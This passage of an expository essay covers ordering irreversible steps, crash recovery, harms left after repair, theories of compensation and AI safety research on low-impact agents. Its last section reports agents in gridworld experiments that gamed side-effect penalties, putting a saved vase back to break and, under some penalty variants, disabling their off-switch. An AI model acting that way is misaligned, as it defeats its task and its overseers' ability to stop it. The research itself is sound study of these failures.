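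The same reasoning works for longer plans. Let $p_i$ be the probability that step $i$ fails and $L_i$ the cost of giving it up once it has succeeded. Suppose that failures are independent, that the order doesn't change the costs, and that any failure means calling off the whole plan. For two neighbouring steps, doing $i$ before $j$ is cheaper on average if

$$(1-p_i)\,p_j\,L_i < (1-p_j)\,p_i\,L_j.$$

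The left side is the expected loss when $i$ succeeds and $j$ then fails, and the right side is the same for the opposite order. Dividing both sides by $p_i\,p_j$ gives each step a score of its own:

$$L_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The best order runs from the lowest score to the highest. The room scores $40 \times 0.8 / 0.2 = 160$ and the ticket $400 \times 0.9 / 0.1 = 3{,}600$, so the room comes first. A step that costs nothing to cancel scores zero and belongs at the start. As the chance of failure approaches zero, the score grows without limit, so a step that can't fail belongs at the end. These two extreme cases give roughly the database rule.

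In between, the two can disagree. If the hotel were full only 1 time in 100, the room would score 3,960, and buying the ticket first would have a slightly lower expected loss, 3.60 euros against 3.96, because a room that is nearly always available is nearly retriable. But the rule limits the worst case, since someone who books the room first can never lose more than 40 euros. That limit is surely worth an average of 36 cents to a person who can't afford to lose 400 euros.

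The traveller can book the room, hire a car and reserve a table without much thought, because she can cancel them all if the plan falls through. She only has to be careful before she buys the ticket, when she should check that everything else that could fail has already succeeded. So even a workflow with twenty steps may need prevention at just one point. A travel agency that wants the customer's approval can ask for it there instead of for each reservation.

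Booking the room is also a better check than looking up whether the hotel has rooms available, because a booking holds the room until she has the ticket. If she only looks, someone else may take the last room a minute later.

Splitting a step can make the pivot smaller. Suppose the airline lets the traveller hold a seat for a day for free, and that nine out of ten failed purchases fail because the seat is gone and the tenth because the bank declines her card. If she holds the seat, then books the room, then pays for the seat, she loses the 40 euros only if her card is declined. That happens in about 1.1 per cent of the cases where she has a seat, so the expected loss falls from 4 euros to about 0.44. Garcia-Molina and Salem also treated the design of the database and of the long transaction as part of the problem, since a transaction can run as a saga only if there are good places to divide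 it.

### When one pivot is not enough

Now suppose the traveller is going for the opera, and the opera ticket is also non-refundable. Neither order is safe, because whichever ticket she buys first, the other may sell out before she can buy it. She can look for a version of one ticket that she can hold or return, perhaps at a higher price, or accept the risk.

Sometimes the pivot has to come before a step that can fail. For example, a consulate may want to see a paid ticket before it decides on a visa. The traveler can't solve this by rearranging her bookings, but it might help to ask the consulate about her chances before she buys the ticket.

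A plan can also succeed if an alternative is available when a step fails. In 1990, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed flexible transactions, which rely on the fact that more than one database can often do the same job. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent who withdraws the fare from one of two accounts, buys a non-refundable ticket and then rents a car. If the rental fails, the agent books a seat in a limousine. The rental can fail permanently even though it comes after the pivot, but this does no harm as long as the limousine has a free seat. If the limousine may be full too, the last alternative should be something that is always available, such as the city bus.

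Here the substitute replaces a step, whereas compensation produces a substitute for the earlier state. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham loosen the requirements further by letting a designer mark some steps as non-vital. The saga can commit without those steps, so a trip can go ahead even if a restaurant has no table.

They also describe ways to handle a step that has no compensation by delaying its commit. If the steps run in parallel, the system can let that step do its work but commit it only when the saga commits. If the steps run in sequence, this would hold up every later step that is waiting for the commit. The system can instead let the step signal that it has finished without committing, so the next step can start. Or the step can pass its uncommitted changes to the saga, which commits them or rolls them back at the end.

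All of these methods bring back some of the waiting that sagas were meant to remove, because changes stay uncommitted until the saga ends, which holds up conflicting transactions. They also work only for actions that can wait. A confirmation letter can usually go out at the end, but a plane ticket can't wait until then if the consulate wants to see it partway through.

### Messages that have left the system

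Something may have to be secured before an irreversible step in case the computer crashes, as well as in case someone changes their mind. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, covers programs made up of several processes that exchange messages and regularly save their states to storage that survives a crash. After a failure, a process restarts from one of these saved states, called checkpoints.

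Messages between the processes complicate this. Suppose that process P sends a message to process Q, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint that it saved before sending. Q now has a message that P's restored state has no record of sending. To make the states consistent, Q has to roll back to a point before it received the message. That may force other processes to roll back too, and in the worst case they all return to the beginning. This is similar to the cascading abort in the last section. It can lose a lot of work, but it is possible because every process involved can roll back.

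A printer can't roll back the characters it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed to a customer. Elnozahy and colleagues model all such devices as one special process, the outside world, which never rolls back. The output commit problem is that before the system sends anything there, it must ensure it can recover the state from which it sends, whatever fails afterwards.

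Suppose a customer with 500 euros in her account withdraws 100 from a cash machine. The bank's computer reduces the balance to 400 in its working memory, sends the machine the command to pay, and crashes before it has saved anything. It restarts from a checkpoint where the balance is still 500, although the customer already has the 100 euros. If the computer saves the new balance before it sends the command, the deduction survives a later crash.

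Saving ensures that the bank will never have to reverse the payment merely because of a crash, though it doesn't make the payment reversible. Requests from outside need similar care, since the customer may have left by the time the computer restarts and can't type in her request again. Programs commonly save each incoming message before acting on it.

The system can avoid saving its complete state before every output by logging the events whose outcome it could not have predicted, such as the arrival of a message. It can later replay these events in the same order from the last checkpoint. Some systems write each event to safe storage before anyone can see its effects, which makes recovery simple but slows down normal work. Others write the log in the background while the program runs. These systems must wait for the log to catch up before sending anything to the outside world, so the delay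 falls mainly on output.

Recovery in this field does not require the original state either. Elnozahy and colleagues say that the system can be restored to a state it was never in, as long as it could have reached that state without any failure and the state agrees with everything the outside world has already seen. The restored state may therefore reflect a different message order from the original one. But if the customer has her 100 euros, every acceptable state has to include that payment.

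Careful ordering still leaves a small gap. If the computer crashes just after saving the new balance, the bank's records may not show whether the machine received the instruction to pay. The customer could then be paid twice if the computer resends the instruction, or get nothing if it doesn't. To find out what happened, someone has to check the machine itself, if necessary by counting the notes left in it.

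## Harms that remain after the state has been restored

Suppose a customer tries to withdraw 100 euros on Friday evening, and the cash machine debits her account without paying out. On Monday someone opens the machine, counts the notes and finds the error, and the bank puts the money back into her account. Her balance is now what it should have been, but she has spent the weekend without the money. Whether the bank has put everything right depends on whether only her balance matters, or also what happened to her before the correction.

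### Final states and histories

Let a history $h = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$ be the sequence of states that the world passes through. If only the final state matters, the value of a history has the form

$$V(h) = f(s_n).$$

Any two histories that end in the same state then have the same value, so a perfect restoration leaves nothing to regret. If the history matters too, it can leave a great deal. In a simple case,

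$$V(h) = f(s_n) - \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} d(s_i),$$

where $d(s_i)$ is the harm that someone suffers while the world is in state $s_i$. A repair improves the final state and stops the sum from growing, but it can't remove what the sum already contains.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, drew a related distinction between principles of justice. Under an end-state principle, only the pattern of who has how much counts. If one person has ten of something and another has five, the distribution is exactly as just when they swap. Under a historical principle, how people came by what they have also matters, so the swap may be an injustice. This distinction does not match the formula exactly. Nozick would still count a principle as end-state if it gave someone more now because he had less earlier, since that principle depends only on amounts and not on what people did. If a man secretly borrows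 a ring and returns it before its owner opens the drawer, she suffers nothing at any moment, so the sum is zero, but he has still taken her ring without asking.

Someone who wants to judge only final states can add variables to the state that record the past, but then the restoration no longer counts as perfect, as with the fumes in the workshop.

### What a restoration can leave behind

An action destroys information when several earlier states lead to the same later one. For example, an archivist takes ten undated letters out of a box, reads them and puts them back sorted by length. No letter is lost or damaged, but their owner had kept them in her own order, which might have shown when she received them. Any of the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders would have ended up as this one, so nobody could tell which was the original, even if the archivist restored it by chance.

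Deleting disclosed information doesn't undo the disclosure, because the people who saw it still know it. If a clinic mistakenly emails a patient's test results to her employer, he may delete the email when the clinic asks, but he still knows what the results said. The clinic can't take that knowledge back, just as a computer system can't take back messages it has sent to the outside world. A disclosure does less lasting damage if the sender can make the information useless, as a company can by changing a leaked password. The clinic can't do this because it can't change the patient's diagnosis.

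Harm can also build up before the repair. Suppose an electricity company cuts off the wrong flat, reconnects it three days later and cancels the bill for the disconnection. This restores the supply and the account, but the tenant has spent three evenings in the cold. If harm builds up at a steady rate $r$ and the repair comes after a time $\tau$, the total is $r\tau$, so halving the repair time halves the harm. Many harms don't build up steadily, though. An hour without power does most tenants little harm and two days without it spoils the food in the freezer, while a tenant who depends on a breathing machine may be in danger within minutes.

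Some harm remains because the people harmed don't notice it. Suppose a bank overcharges 10,000 customers by 2 euros each and refunds everyone who complains. If 3 per cent of the customers notice and complain, the bank pays back 600 euros and keeps 19,400. Every complaint leads to a full refund, so a manager who looks only at the complaints will conclude that no harm is left.

The last kind of remaining harm is the loss of a person, record or tool that a later repair will need. For example, a technician restores an office's failed server from the only backup, and the backup drive breaks just after she copies the last file. Everyone can work as before, but until someone makes a new backup, another failure would be permanent. The office would be in a similar position if the technician left and no one else knew how to restore the server. This harm is easy to overlook because it makes no difference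 until something else goes wrong.

### When harm spreads

Delay is worse when the harm spreads. Consider a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Let $N$ be the number of infected computers, $g$ the rate at which this number grows on its own, and $c$ the number of computers that technicians can clean per day. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = gN - c.$$

The number of cases falls only if $gN$ is less than $c$, that is, while

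$$N < \frac{c}{g}.$$

If the number of cases doubles every day, $g = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and with 100 repairs a day the limit is about 144 cases. The worm reaches that limit from a single infected computer in about seven days if nobody intervenes.

If the technicians start with $N_0$ cases, below the limit, they finish after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\frac{c/g}{c/g - N_0}.$$

| Repairs begin after | Cases by then | Time needed | Repairs needed |
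|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 32 | 9 hours | 36 |
| 6 days | 64 | 20 hours | 85 |
| 7 days | 128 | 3.1 days | 315 |
| 8 days | 256 | no end | no end |

Waiting from the sixth day to the seventh nearly quadruples the work. If the technicians wait one more day, they can never catch up. A day later there are about 368 cases, even though they have cleaned 100 computers.

Hiring more technicians helps little. With 200 repairs a day, the limit rises to about 289 cases, but the worm reaches it only one day later. Slowing the worm instead, so that it doubles every two days, raises the limit by the same amount, and the worm takes about 16 days to reach it. A rule against exchanging programs between departments could therefore help more than a much larger repair team.

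The simplified formula assumes that technicians find every infected computer as soon as they are free to work on it, and that plenty of uninfected computers remain. A real outbreak slows down when few uninfected computers are left, and the technicians may catch up then, but by that time the worm has reached nearly every computer. If the worm also steals passwords, each infection exposes them, and cleaning the computer does not make them secret again.

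### Why not allow any harm that the offender pays for?

Money can make up for some of these harms. For example, the electricity company could pay the tenant for his three cold evenings. Nozick asked why a society should forbid any violation of people's rights instead of allowing it if the offender compensates the victim. Lawyers face a practical version of this question when they choose between liability and regulation.

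Nozick defines full compensation as what leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been without the act. This is the hypothetical baseline from the first section. He openly sets aside most of its difficulties, such as what to do if her position was already getting worse, but he does assume that she takes reasonable steps to limit her loss.

One obvious problem is that offenders often get away. If an offender has a chance $p$ of being caught, a duty to pay is unlikely to deter him when

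$$p\,(C + D + E) < (1-p)\,G.$$

Here $G$ is the offender's gain if he escapes, $C$ the compensation, $D$ the distress of arrest and trial, and $E$ the cost of finding and trying him. If the police catch one offender in five, $C$, $D$ and $E$ must total at least four times $G$. A penalty on top of the compensation can make up any shortfall. But Nozick thinks there would be reasons to forbid some acts even if every offender paid in full.

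One reason is that full compensation leaves all the gains from an exchange with the person who takes. Suppose the carpenter would pay up to 100 euros for her colleague's plank, and he would sell it for 40 or more. If she asks him first, they will agree on a price in between, and both will gain. If she takes the plank and pays full compensation, she pays 40 euros and keeps the whole gain of 60. Nozick sees no reason why one side should get everything. A court could order her to pay the price they would have agreed on, but Nozick points out that the best way to find that price is to let them negotiate.

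Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, tested this argument on a harder case. A father sees his daughter drowning, and a fisherman nearby will lend his rope only for $4,000. If the father takes the rope and pays for its use afterwards, the argument about gains shows at most that he owes more than full compensation, not that he must leave the rope alone. Rabinowitz adds that it would be unfair to make him pay the market price to someone exploiting his misfortune. This seems right, and it means the argument is mainly about how much an offender should pay. It supports a ban only where both parties have time to negotiate and neither is at the other's mercy, as with the plank.

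Nozick's second reason is fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and received $2,000 may think the money was worth it. If a stranger tells him that he may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does, he will spend the month afraid. The attacker could also pay his victim for this fear, but nobody would pay the people who were afraid but never attacked. Nozick therefore distinguishes private wrongs, which people do not fear if they know they will be fully compensated, from wrongs that concern the public. For example, few people would fear having their car taken if they knew they would be paid for the car and the inconvenience.

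He concedes that the argument fails if the duty to pay is enough to deter attackers, because people would then have little to fear. He also wonders whether people who grew up among frequent attacks would get used to them, in which case fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we forbid assault. Rabinowitz calls the argument irrelevant to whether people have a natural right not to be assaulted, since it depends on the effects of a general policy and not on what one person does to another. Rabinowitz has a point, because a man who has learned not to fear a broken arm surely still has a complaint when someone breaks it.

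Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, raises another objection, taken from the economist Murray Rothbard. Rothbard argued that if people may use force against whatever they fear as risky, they can justify any tyranny. Nozick has a partial answer, because he considers forbidding only acts that violate someone's rights. Fear of a neighbour's politics would therefore not be grounds for a ban. The objection is stronger against bans on acts that only might violate someone's rights, and Warren notes that Nozick even allows force against procedures whose risks nobody knows.

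The third reason is that some injuries may be impossible to compensate fully. If so, a rule that permits these injuries only with full compensation forbids them in practice. Death is the clearest example, because money paid to the victim's estate does not help the victim.

Rabinowitz objects that this covers too little, because many assaults carry only a slight risk of such an injury. It could also cover too much, since trains and mines sometimes kill bystanders and Nozick does not want to forbid them. He suggests that people could sell the right to the payment for their death while they are still alive. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 and the payment is a million euros, this right is worth at most 10 euros. Everyone then gets a little for bearing the risk, although the person who dies is not fully compensated. So the fact that an injury can't be compensated is a strong reason to forbid inflicting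 it on purpose, but it isn't enough to decide which risks to allow.

Nozick did not want to forbid every violation either, because people cause accidents and sometimes nobody can find out beforehand who the victim will be, except at enormous cost. He would allow some of these acts if they cause no general fear and the person responsible pays compensation, but he admits that he has no precise principle for choosing them. The legal theorist Randy Barnett, whom Warren quotes, thinks even this goes too far, because paying afterwards can't make an aggression permissible in the way that paying beforehand can make an exchange permissible. In *The Shape of Lockean Rights*, Arneson (2005) worked through Nozick's questions with examples and was drawn to a quite different conception of rights.

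### Compensation for the same ends or for others

Goodin (1989), in *Theories of compensation*, explains the limits of payment without claiming that some losses are infinite or impossible to measure. He accepts that enough money may leave a person as well off overall as she was before, but he distinguishes two kinds of compensation. One gives people new means to the same ends, as when someone who has lost his sight gets an assistant to read to him. The other offers them different ends, as when a widow gets a cruise. She may enjoy the cruise enough to be as well off overall as before, but she is "differently off".

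Economists usually ignore this difference, because if someone likes two bundles of goods equally, it should not matter which one she has. Goodin replies that she never agreed to the exchange. If someone sells a woman's house behind her back for a price she would have accepted, she still has a complaint, because the decision was hers to make. Compensation of the second kind also forces people to drop plans they have built their lives around. In his view, only compensation of the first kind can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. Victims should still get the second kind, which is better than nothing, but nobody should plan to inflict a loss on the grounds that the victims will receive it.

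He illustrates this with a dark street where two rapes are predictable. Street lighting would cost £3,000, and compensating the two victims would cost £2,000. It is right to compensate victims after a rape, but that does not justify leaving the street dark because compensation is cheaper.

People's own choices fit the distinction too. In an example Goodin takes from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that lowers her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 per cent. At that rate, a healthy breast is worth $100,000 to her. But she may sensibly insure only for the medical costs of a mastectomy, because the insurance money would not restore the breast. Someone who judged the harm by her insurance coverage would therefore greatly underestimate how much she wanted to prevent it.

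Money can sometimes replace what a person lost. Suppose a carpenter saws up a colleague's plank. If it was an ordinary one, she can pay him for another and he can still build what he had planned. But if it came from a tree in his grandfather's garden, he can't buy another like it. The carpenter has to know what he valued about the plank before she can tell whether she can replace it, and the easiest way to find out is to ask him before she saws.

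Goodin leaves room for governments to cause some irreplaceable losses. A commission planning a third London airport asked residents how much money would make up for having to move, and 8 per cent said that no sum would. He thinks they meant that money can't replace lost friends. The airport might still have been worth building, but these residents would have had grounds for complaint even after being paid.

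### A test for relying on repair

Before relying on repair, a person can name what matters, ask whether it depends on what happens along the way or only on the final state, and ask how long the harm will last before the repair. Suppose a man wants to borrow his neighbour's ladder while she is out. One thing that matters is that she ends up with an undamaged ladder. That depends only on the final state, so if he scratches the ladder, he can repaint it.

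It also matters that the owner can use her ladder when she needs it. This depends on what happens while the ladder is gone, not just on whether it comes back, but the harm starts only when she goes to fetch it and ends when the borrower returns it. He can keep the harm small by returning the ladder within the hour or by leaving a note saying where it is.

She may also care about deciding who uses her things. Once he carries the ladder away without asking, he has taken that decision from her, and returning the ladder quickly doesn't undo that. The harm from the clinic's email is likewise complete once the employer has read it. Only prevention works in cases like these, and here it takes one phone call.

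## Agents built to avoid or clear up side effects

People usually know without being told that they should return a borrowed ladder, but an agent, a computer program that chooses its own actions, has only what its designers gave it. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a separate constraint for each thing it had to leave alone, and nobody can write a complete list of those for a household, much less for the internet. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for general ways to make an agent do its task without doing much else.

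### The pink car

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined an agent whose task is to paint a car pink. The agent builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and apply the paint. If its operators change their minds and switch it off halfway through, the machines it has already built may keep going.

Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if the operators can stop it at any point and the steps already taken, together with stopping, change very little. The agent can make this plan abortable by building each machine to destroy itself on a signal and to pass this feature on to its copies. It has to do so before it releases the first machine because the machines, like the worm in the last section, could soon outnumber anything sent to clean them up.

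An exit of this kind helps only if someone decides to use it. Yudkowsky also described low-impact agents, which would avoid large side effects without anyone having to stop them. The hope is that "change as little as possible" is easier to define than "do nothing bad", which depends on everything people value. Defining it is still hard. When the agent has painted the car, the owner will notice and the neighbours may laugh, and nobody wants the agent to prevent that. An agent that cures cancer but tries to keep everything else unchanged might even kill people to bring the number of deaths each year back to its old level.

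### A price on every change

Most later work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to what the agent does. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty from it. When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it receives

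$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters.

Suppose an agent loses 10 points for breaking something. It will walk around a vase if a shortcut through it gains only 1 point, but it will break eggs to make an omelette worth 50. A strict rule against irreversible actions would have ruled out the omelette. The drawback of the penalty is that the agent will also break the vase if the shortcut gains 11 points, whereas a "don't disturb" constraint would forbid that however large the gain.

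The measure $d$ needs some care. Let $R(x;y)$ say how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and an unreachable one scores 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance does not matter and only irreversible changes count.

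The obvious measure is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It jumps to its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which averages the loss over all states $s$ in the set $S$ of possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

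Imagine a room with ten vases that the agent can break but not mend. If a state records only which vases are whole, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, and all of them are reachable at the start. After $k$ breakages only $2^{10-k}$ remain, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ and intact vases in the baseline,

$$d_{RR} = 1 - 2^{-k}.$$

The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, while the obvious measure gives 1 in every case. This is an improvement, but the tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine is hardly more careful than it would be under the obvious measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help.

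### What to compare with

A designer can compare the present with one of two baselines: the starting state, or inaction, which is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. This is the same choice as the one between cleanup targets in the first section.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be restored. Agents penalized for lost reachability relative to the starting state took the sushi off the belt, although it had nothing to do with their task. When the penalty instead used the inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, they left the sushi alone because the customer would have eaten it anyway.

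The inaction baseline fails in another of these worlds, where a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Suppose it then loses 1 for each step in which the vase is whole but would have been broken by then if the agent had done nothing. If the vase stays safe for 15 more steps, the agent ends up with 35. If the agent puts it back and it breaks three steps later, the agent ends up with 47. Putting the vase back is offsetting, and in the experiments agents with the inaction baseline did it under most versions of the penalty. The exceptions were versions that counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so under those versions there was nothing to offset. An agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe.

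*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in just the latest step. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing from then on. Otherwise it could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because the vase is still whole when the agent lets go.

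This baseline removes the incentive for useful cleanup as well as harmful cleanup. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to the store and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the baseline already includes the broken vase and the agent has no incentive to close the door.

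The table shows what an agent does when penalized for lost reachability, with $\gamma_r$ below 1. In the door example, nothing would change if the agent stayed at home, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase saved from the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it from the customer | leaves it safe | closes the door |
| Inaction | leaves it alone | puts it back to break | closes the door |
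| Stepwise inaction | leaves it alone | leaves it safe | lets the wind break the vase |

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills anyway, so a penalty based on stepwise inaction wouldn't apply to spilling coffee on the seats. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on early proposals for low-impact agents, noticed a problem that arises when two agents would each take over the whole job if the other failed. Each can conclude that its own impact is close to zero because the job would get done without it.

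### Cleaning up without cancelling the result

Putting the vase back on the belt and closing the door both return the environment to the baseline. People want the agent to close the door but leave the vase off the belt, because the task was to keep the vase safe and the open door was only a side effect. A penalty based only on states and baselines can't distinguish these cases. If it rewards cleanup, it can also reward undoing the task's result. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive, but it also removes the incentive to clean up.

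In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and expressing the difference in the task reward. The designer rewards the agent for every step in which the vase is whole, rather than once for lifting it off the belt. An agent that puts the vase back then loses the later rewards. This seems a reasonable demand on the designer, who has to specify the task anyway and doesn't have to list the side effects.

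However, it protects only the results that the designer names. In the cancer example, a reward for healthy patients would stop the agent from making them ill again, but not from raising deaths elsewhere to offset the drop. The cleanup target in the first section has the same gap. Suppose the carpenter puts up her shelf and a colleague fills it with books that had been in a box. The goal mentions only the shelf, and without the shelf the books would still be in the box, so a cleaner that followed the goal literally would pack them up again. A person would see that the shelf is there to hold books, but nobody has a general definition that separates such welcome consequences from the rest.

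### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner and colleagues start from the possibility that the designer has given the agent the wrong reward. The designer can correct the reward later, but that is little use if a factory robot has smashed the equipment by then. So the agent should stay able to pursue other goals, including ones that nobody has told it about. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of kind $i$ that the agent can expect to collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and pursues only that reward afterwards. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

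$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The agent multiplies this by a weight $\lambda$, divides by the total it could collect after doing nothing, and subtracts the result from its task reward.

The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers assigned to states. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. They take this as evidence that very different goals depend on the same things, so that protecting a few arbitrary goals protects many others.

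The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In one of the five gridworlds, the episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled the switch. The variant that counted only losses disabled it, and so did relative reachability. The full method left it alone and also avoided the side effects in the other four worlds. A simpler version, which learned without a model of the world, failed this test because it looked only one step ahead. If staying on is worth 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch now and staying on for good is worth 250, while doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. Because the difference is only 1, disabling the switch now looks almost harmless.

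Tests on five small grids can show that one design makes a mistake that another avoids, but they are weak evidence of how either would do in an office. Even in the grids, the results are sensitive to the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Finishing the task earned the agent $1 - \lambda$, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's chance to pursue anything else. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished. The method is also a poor basis for cleanup because it counts gains, so an agent that clears a cluttered bench is penalized for making many goals easier to reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to agents based on language models by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers and raising or lowering the weight according to how much harm occurs.

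The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a simple reason why side effects matter, which is that someone will probably want another task done in the same place. It rewards the agent for leaving future tasks achievable. Let $F(i)$ be the probability that task $i$ comes next. If it would take $n_i$ steps from the present state and $n'_i$ steps from the state that inaction would have produced, then in a deterministic world the extra reward is proportional to

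$$\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}.$$

Because of the maximum, the agent gains nothing by saving sushi that the customer would have eaten anyway. No future task involving that sushi was achievable by default, so $n'_i$ is infinite. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, under this rule, an agent with no task of its own in a deterministic world can do no better than follow the default. The incentives are the same as those of relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so the argument also justifies that penalty, which had lacked a justification.

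In the hardest tests, the agent collected coins in a room with boxes that it could get permanently stuck against the walls. Collecting a coin is itself irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward whatever it did, and it got every box stuck, whether there were two or three. The future-task agent got none stuck when there were two. With three, the exact calculation ran out of memory. When the agent used a neural network to estimate the result instead, it got about one box of the three stuck on average, and about half a box of the two.

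*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a robot that gets its tasks one at a time. A white block is in the way of the first task, and a short-sighted planner moves it to the blue region. The next task is to put another block in the blue region, so the robot has to move the white block again. A planner that estimates how much work likely future tasks will take moves the white block to the white region during the first task, which is slightly more work at first.

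### Side effects on others

These measures mostly concern what the agent itself can still do, which may differ from what others can still do. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) instead considers which goals of others a plan makes unreachable. In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, so it scores 3, where lower is better.

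The truck can also clean up to three squares. In the better plan, it takes a different route and cleans some of the squares as it goes, so that the beaver can get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain. Only the wood is lost, so the score falls to 1. The raccoon can no longer take its planned path, though, so the score is 2 if it counts spoiled plans instead of lost goals. Both scores can weight each goal, for example by the probability that someone will want to pursue it next.

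Here the planner chooses the route and the cleaning together. If a truck that could clean only three squares took the shortest route before planning the cleaning, there might be no three squares it could clean to open a path. The model assumes that the truck finishes before anyone else acts, so it leaves out everything that can go wrong when others act between the task and the cleanup.

### Learning to put things back

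A robot that learns by trial and error needs someone to put everything back after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had simulated robots learn to do this themselves. Each robot learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returns to the starting conditions. Before the forward policy takes an action, the robot estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. It goes ahead only if

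$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is too low, the robot drops the action and starts resetting, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is roughly the probability that the reset will work. The robot calls for human help, a hard reset, only after a set number of failed attempts. Unlike the exit in the pink car example, which the agent designs in advance, the robot's ability to reset improves with practice, so it can safely explore further over time.

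In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without making learning take longer. A robot arm that pushed a puck, and could knock it out of reach, eventually did as well with half as many hard resets as one that got a hard reset after every attempt. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended up running better, probably because it spent less time lying at the bottom. Allowing more reset attempts before each hard reset also helped. With one attempt, the puck-pushing robot needed 64 per cent fewer hard resets than usual. Allowing four attempts cut the remaining hard resets by a factor of 2.5 but somewhat reduced the reward.

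The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the robot needs them most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several networks, usually 20, to make separate estimates. With only one network, the puck-pushing robot failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets.

Resetting helped even where nothing could go permanently wrong. A robot that practised catching a ball in a cup without resetting held on to the ball once it had caught it, so it never learned to catch it from below. In another task, inserting a peg in a hole, the insertion itself was the reset. The robot pulled the peg out a little, put it back, and pulled it out further as it improved. A robot that practised only insertion never learned the task.

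With this method, the robot learns from its mistakes, so it has to fall off a cliff, or something like one, before it can learn to avoid cliffs. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block that has slid out of reach. All the experiments were in simulation, where a program can check directly whether everything is back in place, while a real robot has to judge that from its sensors.

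Most importantly, the reset policy undoes the task. It takes the ball out of the cup so the robot can practice again, but a customer may want the ball left there. To use the policy for cleanup, a designer would have to reward it for reaching the cleanup target instead of the starting conditions. That should also keep the robot from rejecting useful irreversible actions, such as baking a cake. *Leave no Trace* doesn't test this change in any of its experiments.

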